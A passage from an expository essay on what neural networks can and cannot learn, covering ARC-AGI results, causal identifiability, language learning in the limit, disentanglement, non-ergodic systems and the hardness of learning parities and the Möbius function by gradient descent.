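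A model that applied the rule letter by letter would not show this gap, and neither would a model without any rule, since guessing would almost never produce an improbable sentence. GPT-4 seems to have combined a partial procedure with expectations about what people write. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. o1 did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy still depended on probability. The best-known evidence on how the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 handle unfamiliar tasks comes from a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

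### Skill and the acquisition of skill

François Chollet proposed the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. If two chess programs play equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

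An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private for scoring. OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% on the first version in December 2024. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2025), said that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is little evidence of how intelligent a system is.

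ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, requires solvers to combine several concepts. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid and a set of legal actions and has to discover the rules and the goal. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. The Decoder and ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported the 2025 scores below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest.

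| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | 1–2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, the winning competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
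| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The 2025 gains did not settle the matter, because there were signs that the models' training data had wide coverage. ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models' performance was tied to their knowledge of a domain. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a grid of bare numbers, with no mention of ARC, it correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC uses. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. Chollet still held in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

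Success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to training on the individual puzzles, because the scored games are new to the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that retains its hidden reasoning between moves. In the same set-up, at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra also recorded each game's rules in its own symbolic shorthand, which Fodor and Pylyshyn could cite as an example of a network implementing a symbol system.

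TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 62.7% score is comparable with Sol's 7.8%. That rise is still very large, and the difference between set-ups suggests that the earlier scores understated what the models could do. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. Its score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its weights. This improvement came from the way of working that the researchers supplied, not from more training data.

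These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks cannot cope with unfamiliar tasks. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that a model trained on many games and puzzles has broad coverage of the skills these tests need. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. It does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human.

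In a statement quoted in the online discussion *GPT-6 Astra*, Chollet said that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been about twice as fast as he expected. He had thought a leading model would need about a year to master the benchmark, depending on how directly developers targeted it. The foundation's next version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Recent mathematical discoveries by AI are also relevant to that question.

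### How much data learning takes

Even if models master new tasks, the amount of data they needed first may count against them. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, observes that networks can fail to generalise systematically after training on more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said more broadly that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

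Sutskever gives the example of a teenager learning to drive in about ten hours. But the teenager starts with an evolved visual system and years of experience of moving around. Sutskever anticipated the point about evolution, and TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans* summarises his answer: people also learn faster and more robustly than models in mathematics and programming, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them.

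The answer accounts for evolution but not for earlier learning. A programming student has already spent years on language and school mathematics, and pretraining plays a similar part for a model. Astra learned new games from less experience than people did if pretraining is excluded, but people need far less language than models do over their whole course of learning. Chollet's definition supports counting everything from the start, because it adjusts for prior knowledge when judging how efficiently a system learns.

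It is also unclear how much of this need for data comes from gradient descent itself. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning methods of 2025, trains a network of only 76,000 weights, starting from random values, on a single puzzle and no other data. Its loss favors short descriptions of the puzzle, and it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde achieved that score with a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the two methods scored only about 4% and 7%. By late 2026, however, a model of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard. Gradient descent can therefore learn some rules from a handful of examples, at least when the designer's choices suit the puzzles.

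## The view that some knowledge is missing from the data itself

A designer can give a network a better inductive bias, but some questions stay open no matter how many examples it sees, as with the three-bit strings when the source never emits one that begins with 11. Supporters of the third view think this is true of much of what people want AI systems to know, including the effects of actions and the meanings of words. Their arguments allow the learner unlimited data and computing power, so they concern missing information rather than functions that are too hard to find.

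### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers. The lowest concerns what we observe, such as how many patients who took a drug recovered. The next concerns what would happen if someone acted, for example by giving the drug to everybody. The highest concerns what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that complete knowledge of one layer almost never determines the answers at a higher one, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

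They illustrate it with two structural causal models, which are lists of equations that compute each variable from its causes. X is 1 if a patient takes the drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Both depend on two hidden causes, U₁ and U₂, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- **Model A:** X = U₁ and Y = U₂, so the drug does nothing.
- **Model B:** X = 1 if U₁ and U₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. Y = U₁, except that Y = 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1.

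To work out what happens when doctors give everyone the drug, one replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the equation for Y unchanged.

| U₁, U₂ | A: observed X, Y | B: observed X, Y | A: Y if everyone takes the drug | B: Y if everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

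In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs in a quarter of the records, so no number of records is enough to distinguish the models. Yet if everyone were given the drug, half of patients would recover under model A and three quarters under model B. In model B, the drug cures patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who never take it without intervention.

Observational data can also make a harmful drug look helpful. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of the people who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The observed rates are misleading because doctors in this example prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease show that symptom.

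The theorem also applies to neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built causal models whose equations are neural networks, and proved that these can reproduce all three layers of any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables. They also proved that, for almost every such system, some network matches the observations perfectly but gets the effects of actions wrong. A loss that measures only the fit to observations is the same for models A and B, so gradient descent receives no signal that favours the true one.

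Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, calculated how much information is missing. If one of ten lights switches on or off at random and each of the others copies one other light in the set, without loops, an observer only ever sees all the lights on or all of them off. All 10⁹ possible wirings produce this pattern, so identifying the real one takes about 30 more bits. Forcing a light off reveals which others depend on it, because only those are then certain to be off. For a more densely wired system of 21 variables, observation can leave out about 100 bits. If the wiring is random, a learner that only observes has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting every effect right, but ten well-chosen experiments are enough to determine them all.

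Causal inference from observations is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but the learner also needs assumptions. These usually take the form of a causal diagram showing which variables directly affect which others and which share hidden causes. Anyone who knows that no hidden cause affects both treatment and recovery can reject model B, because U₁ affects both. Xia and colleagues train two networks that are consistent with the diagram and match the data, pushing the estimated effect as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other. If the two estimates agree, the data and the diagram together determine the effect.

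### What passive data can teach about experiments

The training data of language models include reports of experiments, which Pearl's conclusion that systems trained only to fit data cannot reason about actions does not account for. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads it. If the training text includes a randomised trial in which three quarters of the treated patients recovered, a model can learn from it what happened when patients were given the treatment. This helps only with effects that someone has tested and reported, and most possible actions have no such record.

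Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn how to experiment from other people's experiments. They trained a transformer to imitate an expert in simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. The expert changed each variable in turn, watched what happened, and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The training data left out every system in which D affects E, even indirectly. In the hardest tests, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best possible ones more often than the choices of four simpler rules did, two of which were based on correlations.

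They found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The task was to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four examples in the prompt covered two of these features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded on the third feature only when the prompt also contained explanations or written reasoning.

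These results are compatible with the hierarchy theorem, since the training data included interventions and the network could carry out its own at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues only let it observe, it could not do the task properly. The simulated systems were also small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Still, the results show that a passively trained network can do more than repeat the causal facts in its data.

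Explanations can also supply information that the examples lack. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

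### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about agents that make near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of changes to their environment, provided they are told what has changed. For almost all tasks in which the decision does not itself affect the environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from such an agent's decisions alone. The model's errors shrink to zero as the decisions become optimal.

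The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might bet on whether a patient will recover, with equal stakes either way. With probability q, everyone takes the drug, and otherwise something prevents recovery altogether. If p is the share of patients who recover when everyone takes the drug, the chance of recovery is q × p. The best bet switches to recovery when this passes one half, at q = 1/(2p). If the agent switches at q = 2/3, we can infer that p = 3/4, as in model B. Under model A, betting on recovery is never better than betting against it.

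The theorem implies that an agent that adapts well must have acquired causal knowledge, whatever its architecture or training. This is compatible with Pearl's argument. Richens and Everitt note that an agent still cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, and in that case it cannot be robust either. So the theorem extends the hierarchy's limit from answering causal questions to coping with distribution shift. If an agent does adapt to every such shift, it must have got the causal information from its data or from its built-in assumptions.

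The requirement is demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable. An agent that copes with fewer may learn only part of the model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world if its goal depends only on the immediate result. Success on a narrow task is therefore poor evidence of causal knowledge. Experiments, including some on simulated orbits, have examined what networks actually learn.

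### Learning a language from examples of it

Data that contains only correct sentences has a different gap, because it doesn't show which sentences are wrong. In 1967 Mark Gold studied this as a game between a teacher and a learner. The teacher picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known list of candidates and presents its strings one by one, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every list of candidates, or even for the regular languages, a simple class that machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

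Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain why in *Language Generation in the Limit*, using whole numbers instead of strings. In a simplified version, one candidate contains all whole numbers, and for each k another contains only those from −k upwards. The teacher presents 0, −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail if that were the answer. The teacher then presents −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −2 upwards", then presents −3, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher lists every whole number, but the learner never settles on the right answer, the set of all whole numbers.

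Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a more modest goal, producing new strings that belong to the language, is always achievable. For any countable list of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually does this without error. In the example this is trivial, because any number larger than those presented so far is valid, whichever candidate the teacher picked. A system can therefore generate valid strings forever without having enough information to identify the language.

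The learner in the example gives up variety, because it never produces a negative number it has not seen, although there may be infinitely many valid ones. If it tries to include them all, it risks going below −k, which corresponds to hallucination in a language model. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-word predictors can both avoid invalid strings and cover all the valid ones. This holds even if the examples are sampled at random rather than chosen by an unhelpful teacher. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) reports that, for some collections, no amount of hallucination lets a generator cover more of the valid strings.

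Kalavasis and colleagues also found that generation can be both valid and complete for every countable collection if the training data includes examples of invalid strings, labelled as such. Developers provide something like these labels when they train models on ratings of good and bad answers.

All these theorems describe what happens in the limit and for the hardest collections, so they don't give the error rate of a real model. A model with a suitable inductive bias may also have far fewer candidates to choose from. People have long used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with such a bias, since they hear few corrections. The positive result shows that some algorithm succeeds, but not whether gradient descent finds one.

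### Whether form can teach meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen the things they talk about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked out, and later asks for help making a weapon against a bear. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot give a useful answer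 because it does not know what the words refer to.

The octopus test has not held up as a prediction about the behaviour of language models, which now give sensible advice on building things. Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas the models have read countless descriptions of catapults and bears. That is fair, but it would mean the octopus failed because its data covered too little, and their original claim was that no amount of form would be enough. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that the test is about causal structure in the world that is only latent in language.

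William Merrill and colleagues formalized the question in 2021. They considered a learner that can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value, much as a program might assert that 2 + 3 equals 5. If each expression's value is the same in every context, the learner can build a complete substitute for meaning. It searches a fixed list of expressions and represents each new expression by the first one on the list that equals it. Equal expressions then get the same representation, even though the learner has never seen their values.

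The method can break down when values depend on context. Two expressions may agree in the first million contexts and differ in the next, and no finite number of checks can rule this out. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages with context-dependent values, no algorithm can build the substitute. Natural languages also depend on context. For example, the truth of "it is raining" depends on where and when someone says it. But the proof concerns exact equivalence across unlimited contexts. A learner could still be right in nearly all the contexts that come up, and people may do no better.

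Other replies question the definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can convey, and that many meaningful words refer to nothing anyone could point at. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found evidence in 2021 that text carries such relations. Language models trained on text represented colour words in an arrangement that partly matches how people perceive the colours.

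Knowing how words relate to each other can still leave out what they refer to. Suppose a text says only that north is opposite south and east is opposite west. If we rotate the map a quarter turn, every sentence remains true, so a reader cannot tell from the text which way north is. Someone could supply the missing information by pointing north and then east. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a similar idea in 2022. They showed language models what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid written out as text, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often work out words it had not been shown. This suggests that text can leave out only a little, at least in domains with a tight structure. Bender and Koller's argument concerns training on form alone, so it does not cover systems that also learn from images or from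 acting in the world.

### Hidden factors

Researchers often want a network to discover without labels the separate factors behind its data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a photograph. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a network cannot identify such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model or the data.

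The reason is easy to see with two factors, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness, that vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new numbers:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A network that builds pictures from a and b can produce exactly the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that uses z₁ and z₂. But a and b each mix size with brightness. Locatello and colleagues showed that for any set of two or more independent factors there are infinitely many such mixtures, whatever the shape of the curves.

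*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained on seven datasets with the leading methods of the time. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method for how well a model separated the factors underlying the data. Without labels, the paper found no reliable way to pick out the models that had separated them well. Some models did, so a method's inductive bias can happen to suit the data, but there is no way to tell from the data alone when it does.

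A little extra information is enough to change this. Suppose the network is trained on pairs of pictures, and the training method uses the fact that exactly one factor differs within each pair. If only the brightness changes, z₂ changes and z₁ does not, whereas a and b both change, which rules out the mixture. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it is enough to know how many factors differ in each pair, without knowing which. Successive frames of a video provide similar information, because most things in a scene stay the same between frames. As with causes, the missing information is about what changes and what stays fixed, and adding more separate pictures does not supply it.

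### Systems without a stable distribution

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest argument of this kind in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They argue that organisms, societies and most of nature are complex systems whose behaviour follows no fixed distribution, so no sample, however large, can represent their future behaviour. Their central concept is ergodicity, the property that a process's average over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs.

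They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is more than 130 times the starting amount, but the typical player has about half a percent of their starting wealth left.

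Learning theory assumes that training examples and later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that non-ergodic processes violate this assumption, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error on later cases. They apply this argument to human intelligence and its environment, and conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

The weather is a fair test of this view, which also covers inanimate nature. The atmosphere is far from equilibrium, no two hurricanes are the same, and the climate is changing. The US National Hurricane Center has nevertheless used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model learned from historical records of weather and cyclones. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its forecasts of storm paths were among the most accurate available, although its training data contained none of those storms.

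In the gamble, for example, wealth never settles into a stable pattern, but the rule for each round never changes. A model can therefore learn the two multipliers and their probabilities from single rounds, and then calculate both the average growth and the typical decline. A weather model likewise learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and that relation can stay much the same while the mix of states shifts. A non-ergodic process can also satisfy the assumption of learning theory, because examples from many separate runs can still come from one distribution.

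Landgrebe and Smith warn that the simple gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, but they accept that these systems can be partially modelled. They could class hurricane forecasts as partial models, useful for a few days and for a few quantities. But once they allow partial models that work on new cases, they can no longer use the lack of ergodicity to tell in advance which tasks are out of reach. They also hold that the human brain, which they regard as entirely physical, responds adequately to new situations without preparation. If so, at least one physical system that learns from limited experience can cope with an unstable environment, and their case has to rest on the separate claim that nobody can build or train a model that does what the brain does.

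## Functions that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent can fail even when the data fully determine the answer and the network is large enough to represent it. The standard example is parity, for which theorists can calculate how little information the gradient contains about the right answer.

### Why the gradient hides a parity

Suppose someone picks a secret subset S of the n input bits and labels each uniformly random input by whether an odd or even number of the bits in S are 1. S could be any of 2ⁿ subsets. The algebra is easier if we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The label is then the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x), which is −1 for an odd count and +1 for an even one.

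Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah analysed this problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Different parities are uncorrelated. In the product χ_S(x)χ_T(x), every bit that S and T share appears twice and cancels, which leaves a product of one or more other bits. Each of those is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average is zero. A guess that is wrong about a single bit of S therefore does no better than any other wrong guess.
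2. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the average of (f(x) − χ_S(x))². For any one weight, write g(x) for the rate at which f(x) changes with that weight. The gradient is the average of f(x)g(x) minus the average of χ_S(x)g(x). Only the subtracted term, the correlation between g and the parity, depends on S.
3. No g can correlate strongly with many parities. The squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to exactly the average of g², much as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length.
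4. The average squared correlation is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ. Summed over all weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most the average squared size of the output's gradient, divided by 2ⁿ.

Two bits are enough to check the third step by hand. Let g be 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 on the other three inputs. Its correlation with each of the four parities (the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂) is 1/4. The squares of these correlations add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which is also the average of g².

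For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, and the part of the gradient that depends on S is typically 1/√(2⁵⁰) of the output gradient's size, or about 3 parts in 100 million. Rounding in single-precision arithmetic can introduce errors of up to 6 parts in 100 million. Averaging over m random examples leaves a sampling error of about 1/√m, so it would take about 10¹⁵ examples to detect the part that depends on S. While these errors hide that part, the weights follow much the same path whatever S is, so the trained network cannot reflect the right subset. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks did no better than guessing once n reached about 30.

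An algorithm from school algebra solves the same problem easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise, and go back to writing bits as 0 and 1. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose that 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1, which then gives s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so S contains the first and third bits. This procedure, called Gaussian elimination, needs little more than 50 examples when n = 50. Any wrong subset agrees with a random example half the time, so it agrees with all 60 of 60 random examples with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them agrees with all 60 is below one in a thousand.

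This argument applies when the subset of bits is unknown. The parity of all n bits is a single fixed function, and whether gradient descent learns it depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that gradient descent succeeds in some networks whose starting weights are randomly +1 or −1, but that adding enough bell-curve noise to those weights makes it fail.

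### Learners that see only averages

The same obstacle affects many methods besides gradient descent. In the 1990s Michael Kearns defined a statistical query learner, which receives averages over the training distribution instead of individual examples. It submits a function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Kearns wanted to describe learners that can tolerate wrong labels, since a few errors barely change an average. A gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent on the whole distribution is a statistical query learner.

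Kearns proved that no statistical query learner can efficiently learn the class of all parities. By the calculation above, a query can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For the rest, an answer that doesn't depend on S is accurate enough, so the learner can't use it to tell which of them is right. With n = 50 and τ = 1/1000, each query rules out at most a million of the 10¹⁵ candidates, so excluding them all takes about a billion queries. Each additional bit doubles the number of queries. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and it holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power between queries.

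However, it doesn't cover every form of SGD, because a small batch can reveal individual examples. The specially built network mentioned earlier, which can learn by SGD whatever an efficient algorithm can, relies on this. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed it to work like a computer, with a program, such as Gaussian elimination, in its starting weights. SGD processes one example at a time, and the resulting weight changes store the examples and carry out the program's steps.

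Which result applies depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. One example shifts an average over b examples by about 1/b, while the average differs from its true value by about 1/√b because of sampling. If gradients are accurate to one part in a thousand, the effect of a single example is detectable in batches well below a thousand, but the average over a batch well above a million is indistinguishable from the true average. In 2021 Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved that SGD can simulate any efficient learner when the effect of single examples is detectable enough, and that it is no more powerful than a statistical query learner when batches are large enough to make that effect undetectable.

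The starting weights also matter. Batches in practice are often small, so Kearns's theorem may not cover real training, but random weights are extremely unlikely to contain a program for solving linear equations. Randomly initialised networks also have a symmetry that Abbe and Sandon's network lacks. A standard fully connected network starts with weights drawn in the same way for every input, so applying the same reordering to the bits of every example doesn't change how well it learns on average. The universality result shows what SGD can compute when the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm, and it gives little reason to expect an ordinary network to find a parity.

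### Few relevant bits, or a staircase

A parity is much easier to learn if S is small. With n = 50 and three relevant bits, there are only 19,600 possible subsets, so the same calculation gives a typical signal of 1/√19,600, or 1/140. Gradient descent can detect that with a moderate number of examples. With ten relevant bits, the number of possible subsets rises to about 10 billion.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested such sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Several standard architectures learned them in a number of steps that grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with the number of relevant bits. This is close to the lower bound for statistical query learners. Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly, but as with modular addition, the networks had made steady internal progress before the rise. The gradient was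 slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and SGD gradually amplified this difference long before it affected the error.

Even functions of the same three bits can differ greatly in difficulty. Compare the single product x₁x₂x₃ with the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

For the sum, the target times x₁ averages 1, while the target times any other single bit averages 0, so the network soon learns x₁. Once hidden units respond to x₁, the gradient also reflects products of x₁ with one other bit, of which only x₁x₂ correlates with the target. The network then detects x₁x₂x₃ in the same way. At n = 50, it in effect chooses among 50 bits, then 49, then 48, for a total of 147 candidates. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit or product of two bits correlates with it, so the network gets no signal about which bits are relevant until it combines all three.

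Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues called the helpful pattern a staircase, and later work generalised it to leap complexity. A function can be written as a sum of products, and these can be added one at a time in different orders. The leap of an order is the largest number of new variables that any one product introduces, and the function's leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders.

| Function | Leap complexity | Candidates at n = 50 |
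|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 50 + 1,176 = 1,226 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 19,600 |

In 2023 Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured that the time SGD needs to learn a function with few relevant variables grows roughly as n to the power of the leap complexity, or as n² if the leap is 1. They proved a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks, with normally distributed inputs and some technical restrictions on how SGD runs.

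The difficulty also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and each bit is +1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. Each bit then averages 1/2. The target times x₁ equals x₂x₃, which averages 1/4, whereas the target times an irrelevant bit averages only 1/16. The relevant bits can therefore be detected individually, although the target function is the same. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz identified a related condition, local correlation, that separates learnable tree-shaped circuits from parities. Including worked steps in the training data can also help, by giving the network simpler intermediate functions to learn.

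### Saddles instead of bad minima

Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even without getting trapped in a bad local minimum, where the loss is higher than the best possible but every small change makes it worse. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied this in tree tensor networks, which arrange nodes in a tree. Each node combines the vectors from its branches with a function that is linear in each vector separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node can compute any logical operation on two bits. A tree of these nodes can therefore compute any formula that uses each input once, including every parity. By Kearns's theorem, gradient descent on the average loss therefore cannot learn some of these functions efficiently.

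Yet Furman and colleagues proved that, if some choice of weights makes these networks fit the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute is also a global minimum. Even without the condition on the size of the weights, any non-optimal point is connected to one with lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

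The remaining obstacles are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. For example, the loss ½(1 − uv)² has a saddle point where the weights u and v are both zero. Changing one weight alone has no effect there, and raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss only from 0.5 to about 0.49. If the product had 25 weights instead of two, raising all of them to 0.1 would lower the loss by only about 10⁻²⁵, so the loss would be almost flat around the saddle.

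The parity of n bits produces saddles of this kind in tree tensor networks. Furman and colleagues found a saddle of order at least n/2 near a half-learned solution. For n = 50, the loss there falls no faster than about the 25th power of the distance moved. The researchers conjecture that other hard functions have similar saddles. Standard non-linear networks can also have bad local minima, so the result shows only that a function can be hard to learn without them. The absence of bad minima cannot by itself explain why networks learn practical tasks, because tree tensor networks have none for parity, which is still hard to learn.

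### Lower bounds for a single function

The parity theorem averages over a very large family of targets, so it does not show whether any one natural function is hard. In *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) answers this question for the Möbius function μ(n), a well-known function from number theory. Its value is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

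Pozdnyakov's networks receive a number either as its remainders after division by d different primes, such as the first d, or as its d digits in some prime base. Each remainder or digit is represented as a position on a circle, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues found had learned modular addition. The networks can have any depth and width, and their initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution. They train by noisy gradient descent, a simplified model of SGD that adds a little random noise to every gradient. The number of steps, the largest allowed gradient and the precision may all grow as powers of d.

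For large enough d, such a network almost never does noticeably better than always answering 0. For any fixed power of 1/d, the probability that the network improves the average squared error by at least that amount falls faster than every power of 1/d when the inputs are remainders. When the inputs are digits, this probability is below exp(−Ad^(1/10)) for some positive constant A.

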